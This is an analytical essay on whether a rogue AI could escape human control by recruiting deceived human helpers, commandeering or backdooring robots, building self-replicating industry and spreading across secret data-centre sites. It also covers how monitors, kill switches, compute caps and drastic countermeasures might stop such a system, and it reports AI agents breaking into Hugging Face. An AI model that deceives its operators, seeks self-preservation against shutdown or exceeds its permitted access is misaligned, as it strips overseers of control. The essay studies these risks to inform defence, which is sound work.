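People who helped an AI might not know what they were agreeing to. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests that AIs acting against their operators could recruit human allies with money, threats, deception or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters" that they would officially own. Most of the staff there could have ordinary jobs with an ordinary-looking company.

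Karnofsky calls these details speculative, and they require the AI to keep a secret for a long time while more and more people learn part of it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems can't cause people to lose control of them. For that to happen, the systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and gaining access to real-world systems, among other things. An AI with its operator's backing would need much less secrecy to hire people.

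Human labour also depends on people being willing and able to work. An AI that relied on a hundred thousand workers would need to keep them fed, housed and fairly content, and a strike could stop its repairs. Cotra points out that the danger changes if the AI needs only hundreds or a few thousand people, because it might then manage with a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors.

### Operating machines that already exist

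The world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 during the year. China accounted for 59 per cent of the new robots, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7 per cent a year, annual installations would double in ten years.

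Most of these robots would be of limited use to an AI that gained control of them. An industrial arm typically stays in one place, has tools for one job, and needs people or other machines to bring it parts. Even a thousand welding arms in a car factory couldn't repair a pump at a power station.

Humanoid robots could do more kinds of work, but there are few of them. In its first count of them, the federation found that companies sold only about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*. Many buyers wanted them for collecting training data, and carmakers testing them typically have fewer than ten. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Their higher figure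 probably includes many robots for research and publicity.

Better control could make existing machines more useful. Binder argues that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than humans for over half a century, but have lacked the ability to see and think. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures under water and perform surgery. Skilled control can achieve a lot even with crude hands. For example, amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

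Those examples are good evidence that simple hardware can do skilled work, but in each case a person with a lifetime of experience in the physical world controlled it, so they don't show that an AI would be as skilled. Binder responds that an AI able to do every remote job must already have mastered spatial reasoning and real-time control, since animation and mechanical engineering require them. That inference seems hasty, because an engineer can design a hinge on a screen without being able to fit one by touch. Brooks's point about missing data on touch applies here too.

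An AI would also need access to robots, which it could rent or buy if its operator backed it. Otherwise, it would have to break into their control systems or, as Karnofsky suggests for new robots, persuade manufacturers to leave hidden ways in. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends designing robots for specialised jobs, requiring set levels of security, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. It also warns that almost any broad limit on what robots can do would reduce economic competitiveness.

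### Having more robots built

Kokotajlo's scenario, as he told it to Rodriguez, moves from hired workers to robots in these steps:

1. A company with superintelligent AI buys car factories, or goes into partnership with their owners, and converts them to make robots.
2. The robots don't need to think for themselves. AIs in a data centre steer their arms as they weld and screw parts together.
3. The factories make vehicles, mining machines, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids.
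4. These machines build more factories, which make more machines, with less and less human labour.

According to the interview's introduction, this could create a robot economy "in months". The company would start with great wealth, and its AI would be far more capable than the human-level AI in most of this discussion.

Converting car factories is realistic. Denain and Rivière find that an existing American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant to electric cars. A new factory in China can open almost as quickly. Tesla's Shanghai plant, for example, went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. New plants in most Western countries take two years or more.

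Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take roughly 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. Labour would not be the main difficulty for a company able to hire millions.

Components are a tighter limit, especially reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong movement. In Denain and Rivière's typical design, each humanoid has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, so

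3 million ÷ 6 = 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

even if every reducer went into a humanoid. This is about 30 times the number built in 2025. Robots with human-like hands could need three times as many reducers or more, since Tesla's Optimus has around 50 actuators in each hand.

Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese manufacturers are expanding quickly. Cameras, bearings and batteries are already plentiful. On-board computers probably wouldn't limit robot production either. SemiAnalysis estimates that one data centre accelerator takes as much chip-making capacity as seven robot computers. At that ratio, 10 million robots would use the capacity needed for about 1.4 million accelerators, roughly a tenth of what the industry seems to be adding in 2026.

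Recent growth varies enormously between types of robot:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable, because going from hundreds of robots to thousands is much easier than going from hundreds of thousands to millions. Denain and Rivière therefore also look at how production responded when wars suddenly raised demand. American production of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War, and then 2.8-fold each year. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even though the need was urgent and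 government money was plentiful.

They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Making 5 to 10 million a year is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. For comparison, DCNews reports a Bank of America forecast of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

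These estimates make "months" look too fast, because preparing factories would take most of the first year. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build robots. A superintelligent AI might find designs with fewer reducers or organise the work much better. It would still have to wait for machine tools to arrive and for metal to be cut, and nobody has good evidence about how much of that time intelligence could save.

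Price would probably not be an obstacle. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked round the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in a thousand hours, or six weeks. This calculation assumes the robot works as well as the person, and it leaves out the cost of repairs, computing and electricity. If the robot wore out after one week, it would have done only about $5,000 worth of work.

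### How fast could the machines multiply?

Once robots can make more robots, growth is limited by how quickly the whole industrial system can copy itself, including its mines, power stations and chip factories. Binder estimates this from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and ore it takes to produce aluminium, and how much aluminium an aircraft maker needs. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry uses.

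Binder adds the robots and computers needed to replace human workers, then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. In this calculation, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

A single imaginary machine gives a sense of why. Suppose the machine can make the equivalent of 0.8 copies of itself each year, after replacing its own worn parts. If every copy joins in the work, the number of machines doubles in

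ln 2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.87 years

or about ten months. If half of the output goes to people instead, the doubling time is about 21 months. Binder's full calculation gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories need extra workers. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would hardly affect the result, since they are a small part of the equipment an economy needs. *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure of about one self-replication a year. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder defends annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

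Raw materials wouldn't stop this growth soon. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so ores could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearer two years. At first, an AI wouldn't need its own mines, because it could buy metal and parts from existing suppliers.

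The annual figure applies only once an automated economy exists. Binder also modelled the transition to one, using a simpler version with 71 industries. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years, which is faster than Denain and Rivière think likely. Investors would bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, so factories might employ more people at first.

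The calculation is good evidence that the laws of supply don't rule out very fast growth if robots can do every job. It can't show when such robots will exist, because it assumes them. The tables also record averages for each industry, so they can show how much a chip factory spends on chemicals, but not that it would have to shut if one supplier of one chemical failed.

Kokotajlo goes much further and gives an upper limit of a few weeks, or possibly hours, for the doubling time of a robot economy, because grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours, using mostly sunlight and water. Living things show that physics allows fast copying, but grass only has to make more grass, while a robot economy has to make steel, motors and chips. Nobody knows how to build a machine that grows like a plant. Most of the argument about the next few decades doesn't depend on growth this fast.

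### Could the AI do without people?

An AI would be self-sufficient if it could keep itself and its supply chain running and growing after every person had died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

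They partly agree, despite the gap between these numbers. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, and he accepts that manufacturers can scale up a good design at a fairly predictable rate. He allows 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Annual output would have to double 12 or 13 times to rise from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 100 million, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a working prototype already exists.

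Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, as was the case with driverless cars. If so, better software would make many existing designs useful at once. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and that the robots use too much energy and break too often.

His point about repairs affects the number of robots at work as well as their cost. In a settled industry,

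working robots = robots made per year × years each one lasts

Factories that made 10 million robots a year could keep 50 million at work if each lasted five years, but only about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Production figures alone are therefore a poor measure of how close AI is to self-sufficiency. Lee gives the example of Starship, a company whose delivery robots already worked well on a university campus six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a mix of maintenance, reliability and low profits.

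They also differ over the last few tasks that machines can't do. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining work would be scattered, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile.

Binder considers a similar problem and is more optimistic about growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because people whose other tasks had been automated could move to the remaining ones. This reasonably answers the claim that a few human tasks would prevent rapid growth. But that economy would still stop if everyone died, so an industrial explosion could begin well before AI was self-sufficient.

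Industry also needs some knowledge that exists only in people's heads. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know how to handle problems that nobody has written down. Cotra expects AI to learn much of this beforehand, since companies will profit from automating the work. A sufficiently intelligent AI could also work it out by reading and experimenting.

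Cotra's answer seems strong for chip factories, where TSMC is struggling to meet enormous demand. It is weaker for small suppliers further back in the supply chain, who may have no reason to pay for training an AI on a process that only three people understand. She thinks general-purpose robots would do those jobs, much as a single language model now handles thousands of minor writing tasks. Her forecast therefore depends on AI's physical skills becoming as general as its language skills.

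Cotra and Lee also disagree about an alternative to robots. Cotra thinks AIs in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research to produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find something that works, but thinks it could take decades. Neither has much evidence on this point, and the disagreement accounts for some of the gap between their forecasts.

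Cotra and Lee both say what would change their minds over the next few years. Cotra would look for better robotic hands, more humanoids and a growing share of automated work in chip and power production. Lee would treat a rapid rise in cheap, reliable humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, since factories could fit machines with bigger knobs.

### Rebuilding from a single robot

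An AI may not need a complete modern economy to sustain itself if it can use what people leave behind. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes imagines an AI on one server, with a solar cell and one remotely controlled robot, in a world without people. The robot builds a crude second robot from old car parts, the two build two more, and the number keeps doubling. Twenty doublings would give about a million robots.

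The number of robots an AI could run depends on how much computing each one needs. In Byrnes's worst case of 10,000 top accelerators per robot, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have run only about 1,600 robots. If each robot needs one accelerator or less, salvaged chips could run millions.

Wear is a more serious problem than Byrnes's short account suggests. The number of robots grows only if each one builds more than one successor before it breaks down, and a robot made from scrap will probably work less well than its maker. Suppose 100 robots build an average of 1.5 successors each, and every generation manages 20 per cent fewer than the one before. The generations would then number

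100 → 150 → 180 → 173 → 133

and would continue to shrink. To avoid this, the robots would have to start making good new parts early on. A thousand robots in an intact factory would have a much better chance than one robot in a field, since they could repair each other and use precise tools.

The AI could use what the collapsed economy left behind, including large numbers of chips and rooftop solar panels, which typically work for 25 years or more. New chips would be the hardest thing to make. Today's methods suit cheap mass production, but an AI that cared only about survival could use slower and simpler equipment, such as machines that draw each chip's pattern with a beam of electrons. It might then not have to rebuild the whole supply chain, but it would still need very pure materials and precise machinery. Bootstrapping is possible in principle, but an AI that relied on it would be taking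 a large risk.

### Causing harm and surviving afterwards

An AI could do great harm long before it could survive without people. Byrnes's examples are starting a pandemic or a nuclear war, neither of which requires a robot economy. The AI might need only helpers, a few machines or control of existing systems. To survive afterwards, it would need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips.

RAND's 2025 study covers the most extreme harm AI could cause, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat. They assessed whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate, but not whether it would try.

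They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, although a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone who caught them. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but they admit, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect."

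According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because society would collapse before the final survivors died, so it would have to keep acting after its technicians had gone. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but not impossible.

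This supports Lee's emphasis on how much an AI depends on people, but it offers little reassurance about lesser catastrophes. A nuclear war that left a few hundred million survivors would count as a failure by the study's test. An AI would not need the fourth ability to cause harm on that scale.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the AI would not have to hurry. Once it had lasting control over people, it could order some of them to make weapons, perhaps for an invented reason. On this view, isolated survivors and a lack of robots are temporary problems. The objection seems right if the AI has secure control, but most of the difficulty is in gaining that control and keeping it while people still run the power stations.

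Dependence on people could also restrain an AI. Byrnes argues that an AI seeking long-term power would have little reason to destroy civilisation while it needed people to generate its electricity and make its chips. It would do better to behave well, earn money and help companies to automate. That automation would remove the AI's need for people, and with it the reason for restraint. The companies' commercial decisions would look much the same whether or not the AI had such a plan.

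An AI's need for human technicians would deter it from harming people only if it wanted to survive and understood that it depended on them. It might pursue a short-term goal without caring what happened to it afterwards. It might also wrongly believe that its robots could maintain a power station, or follow the orders of a person who wanted to cause a disaster. In those cases, the AI would not last long without technicians, but it could still harm people before it stopped working.

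## Would a system housed in a few buildings be easier to stop?

If all of a dangerous AI's computing took place in a few large buildings, people could stop it by cutting the power. The largest such buildings draw more electricity than San Diego, and Epoch AI points out that centralised computing is easy to track. Five companies own most of the hardware, so a government would know which companies to contact. Inspectors could also visit each site, check what the machines were running, and shut off the power if nobody could explain it.

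Large data centres are also hard to defend. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran’s revenge* that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras protect against intruders, not missiles. An AI scattered across millions of cars would be much harder to find and switch off. But how much housing the system in a few buildings helps depends on whether people want to stop a running copy, stop a training run or get rid of the weights.

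### Instances, training runs and weights

Once an operator decides to stop an instance, they can quickly end the program or switch off its accelerators, but noticing the problem can take much longer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

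A company that controls the hardware can stop the agents, but someone has to know that they need stopping. In OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. At 40 tokens a second, 1,200 agents could write about 86 million tokens in that time, so it is understandable that OpenAI aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. Axios reports that Anthropic is focusing more on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage.

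A leading training run is hard to hide because it uses many thousands of accelerators for months. It is also easy to interrupt, but the developer could restart it from the last saved copy. To stop it permanently, people would have to prevent the developer from resuming it on other hardware.

Removing every copy of the weights is much harder. A model with a trillion weights fits on one large disk, which uses no electricity while it sits in a cupboard, so nobody could be sure of having found the last copy. If the developer had published the weights, the task would be hopeless, and open-weight models are often only months behind the best closed ones. But a stored copy can't do anything until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware, so controlling the accelerators is more practical than searching for copies.

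### Spare sites and the trade-off they bring

Cloud companies already spread their services across many data centres for reliability. Chan reports that Amazon groups its data centres into 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, and if one data centre fails, others in its zone can usually take over its work. A company that serves an AI model from several regions keeps the weights in each of them, so destroying one building would not destroy the model.

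A system with lasting goals might seek spare sites because they would help it achieve those goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself. Bostrom later counted surviving and acquiring resources among the instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching many different final goals. Even an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems would prefer two sites to one if the second made it more likely to finish.

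This argument is about systems that pursue a goal consistently over a long time. A model has less need for spare sites if its goals last only for a single task, or if they would be met just as well by another system finishing the job.

Spare sites protect much better against accidents than against a decision to shut the system down. Chan notes that physical attacks on Amazon's data centres had local effects, whereas earlier software failures caused outages around the world. Sites that share software and management can all stop at once. A thousand copies in 39 regions might therefore be about as easy to stop as one copy, if the operator is willing and still in control. An AI acting against its operator would need sites that the operator didn't control, and these would be much harder to keep running unnoticed.

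Suppose the authorities have an 80 per cent chance of shutting down any given site once they try, and that somebody has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each secret site in a given year. With *n* sites,

chance that at least one site survives = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

chance that somebody notices at least one in a year = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Number of sites | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that somebody notices at least one in a year |
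|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 92% |

The percentages are only for illustration, and the formulas overstate the AI's chances because they treat the sites as independent. Investigators who found one site might trace the others through shared payments or suppliers. Every site also needs electricity and human technicians, any of whom might report it.

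More sites also make it harder for the AI to act as a unit. If ten sites each held a complete copy and lost contact, every copy could keep working, but they might repeat each other's work or interfere with each other. A single instance spread over distant sites would run slowly even with good connections. A few well-connected sites would therefore suit an AI that wanted to act fast, although using many would make it more likely to survive an attack.

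Its copies might not keep the same goals either. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an early AI with its own goals would need to secretly solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals its maker intends, to be sure of preserving them. Identical copies avoid this problem at first, but it could arise later if they trained separately or built a successor. The post also argues that a kill switch would be most useful against an AI near human level, since a superintelligence could probably prevent anyone from using it.

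### What happened when drones hit data centres

Two recent wars have shown how well ordinary redundancy copes with physical attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as calling the Emirates attack the first known military action to disrupt a major US technology company's data centre. The strikes affected banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the disruption was mostly local.

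Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions and restore it from backups there (Tom's Hardware, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*). It repeated the advice to move after drone activity disrupted its Bahrain region again later that month. The move was therefore not fully automatic, and it required a usable copy of the customer's data. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently, presumably because they had no copy elsewhere.

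The attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, are more informative about AI. Between 8 and 10 October 2026, drones hit three of its five large data centres. The site at Sasovo, which Yandex describes as its largest, stopped working after a fire. Yandex said its main consumer services were unaffected, and Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reported that public outage monitors showed no sign of a widespread failure in them. But Daily Sabah's *Drone hits data center of Russia's 'Google' in 1st for Ukraine war* lists problems at the websites of some cloud customers, including Russian Railways and a property company, and a bus company near Moscow couldn't sell tickets online.

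Sasovo also housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company used to train its language model. The third was at another of the damaged sites, near Vladimir, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. If all three are disabled, a few drones stopped most of Yandex's large-scale training while much of its ordinary service continued. Yandex has not disclosed the supercomputers' condition, and UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet reporting on an enemy's losses. But an AI company that trained its models at one or two sites and ran them at many could easily lose its ability to train in the same way, while its finished models kept running. Replacing the machines could take a long time because of a worldwide chip shortage.

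By the third strike, services were failing more widely, with outages in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia as well as Russia. UA.News cites a source familiar with Yandex's systems who said that losing one site was manageable, losing two would cause serious problems, and losing three could endanger the core services. Simple arithmetic gives a similar pattern. If a company has *n* equal sites that are normally busy for a share *u* of their capacity, then

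number of sites it can lose = *n* × (1 − *u*)

If a company's five sites are 60 per cent busy, it can lose two and still handle all its work, but losing a third leaves it with only two-thirds of the capacity it needs. At 90 per cent, losing even one site leaves it short. *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, Ukrainian strikes in six regions had pushed Russia's remaining cloud servers to 90 per cent of capacity, and that companies were looking for space in Kazakhstan.

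Redundancy therefore protected these services well against the loss of one building but poorly against repeated attacks. A finished AI model might last longer, because its operator could drop most of its customers and run a few copies on whatever computers were left. The attackers also weren't trying to find every copy of the data, which would have meant tracking it to Kazakhstan.

### What monitoring and treaty proposals assume

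Most plans for controlling advanced AI through its hardware depend on that hardware staying concentrated. Epoch AI argues that governments can regulate leading models fairly easily as long as only a handful of large companies can afford to train them. It thinks this holds whether a company uses a few massive data centres or many smaller ones linked by its own fibre. Training over the public internet would be much harder to monitor, but the projects that do this are still far behind the leading companies.

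*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) identifies AI chips as the main point at which governments could intervene, by limiting who has large numbers of them, monitoring what they are doing, or shutting them off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a global halt to AI development may be necessary, and that preparations should include ways to verify that nobody is secretly continuing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its AI governance work describes the legal, technical and institutional arrangements for a worldwide "off switch".

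A treaty might also cap the size of any computing cluster outside official supervision, for example at 20 H100-equivalents. A server with eight B200 accelerators is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so someone could have used one to join the volunteer run that trained Covenant-72B without breaking the rule. The treaty would need to cover clusters that work together, or limit the total computing used in a training run.

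Even so, a cap could make a secret run far more difficult. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 in a hundred days would take about 100,000 H100s, or 5,000 clusters just within the limit. Splitting the work between clusters also wastes computing, and Epoch AI's rough estimate of that waste would raise the number to about 40,000 clusters, even assuming each could hold such a large model. Secretly organising so many sites seems close to impossible. However, the cap would have to fall over time as developers found ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

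A cap on cluster size would do much less to stop people from running a model that already exists. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually runs on only eight accelerators, which such a cap could allow. Monitoring large sites also misses much of the hardware, since the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database hold less than half of the world's AI computing power. Governments that wanted to control which models people run would have to track chips in much smaller buildings. Proposals based on large data centres would therefore work best before a dangerous model has finished training.

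### Deterrence by threatening data centres

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the vulnerability of data centres. They argue that if one country tried aggressively to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with anything from secret cyberattacks to physical strikes, and that this threat would deter countries from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

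To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree on how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a wider war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and they discuss inspections and off-switches under joint control. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the theory against its critics.

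The attacks of 2026 support the premise that data centres are easy to damage. They give less support to the idea that fear of retaliation would prevent such attacks, since Russia and Ukraine could each hit the other's data centres and both did. Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* quotes President Zelensky describing Ukraine's response as "mirror-like", after weeks of Russian strikes on Ukrainian sites. But the two countries were already at war, so neither had as much to lose by attacking as the United States and China would in peacetime.

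Deterrence also requires the sites to remain vulnerable, and their owners have good reasons to protect them. Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground, and Russia's government has given itself the power to take over important sites that it considers poorly protected from drones. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. Greater resilience might reduce the damage from an enemy attack, but would also make it harder for a rival to stop an American project that threatened everyone.

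Better protection for the buildings would hinder a country's own government less than its rivals, because it could still order the operator to shut the system down. But if the danger is a reckless government, its rivals might be the only ones willing to act, and they would have to act in time. Once the developer had trained the model and copied it to a dozen sites, destroying the training site would delay the next model but would not remove the current one.

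A threat to the building can deter a government or company, which would fear losing its investment. It might not deter an AI acting on its own if the AI had copies elsewhere or expected people to shut it down whatever it did.

### If the AI has already spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do about an AI that had escaped human control and spread, or was about to spread, around the world. Vermeer's RAND paper covers only measures that could work worldwide, and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. They are all unattractive:

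| Measure | What it would take | Main cost or risk | Likely effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Ruined power grids, possible nuclear retaliation | Very uncertain |
| Disabling the system that routes internet traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Loss of services that people depend on | Might contain it |
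| Disabling the system that turns website names into addresses | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them American | The same | Might slow it down |
| Physically disconnecting the internet | Work at more than 1,000 exchange points and on hundreds of undersea cables | The same | Might slow it down |
| Using other AI programs against it | Tools that nobody has yet built | People could lose control of those as well | Might remove it |

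The estimate for nuclear explosions comes from the area that each one would expose to a strong pulse, around 100,000 square kilometres:

10% × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Even a nuclear electromagnetic pulse might not destroy the AI's computers. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the strength of the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar shielding. The attack could wreck the power grid that people need while leaving many of the AI's accelerators intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

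Shutting down the internet would have a similar drawback, because people would have to organise their response without it. The shutdown would also leave existing copies of the AI in place. Disabling the domain name system is the most manageable of the internet measures, but many computers keep their own records of addresses, so it would take about a day for most name lookups to start failing. A capable AI might not need the names.

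Vermeer thinks AI tools have a better chance of stopping a rogue AI. One kind would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI was running on and use up their computing power, while another would find the rogue AI and delete it. The main difficulty is that a tool strong enough to win might itself be hard to control. But the defenders might have whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could take over. Concentrated hardware could therefore help people even against a system that had spread, as long as they kept control of the largest sites.

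Vermeer assumes the AI can operate without human maintenance, which would make it much harder to stop than any present system. He also deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread. He says cutting power would probably be a better choice when the authorities can identify specific targets, and he recommends that countries plan together so that each can act quickly within its own borders.

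Officials could have difficulty identifying which data centres to shut down, even if they had a list of every large one. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible. Cutting a building's power would stop all the agents running there, even if they came from several companies, but officials would first have to know that it was the right building.
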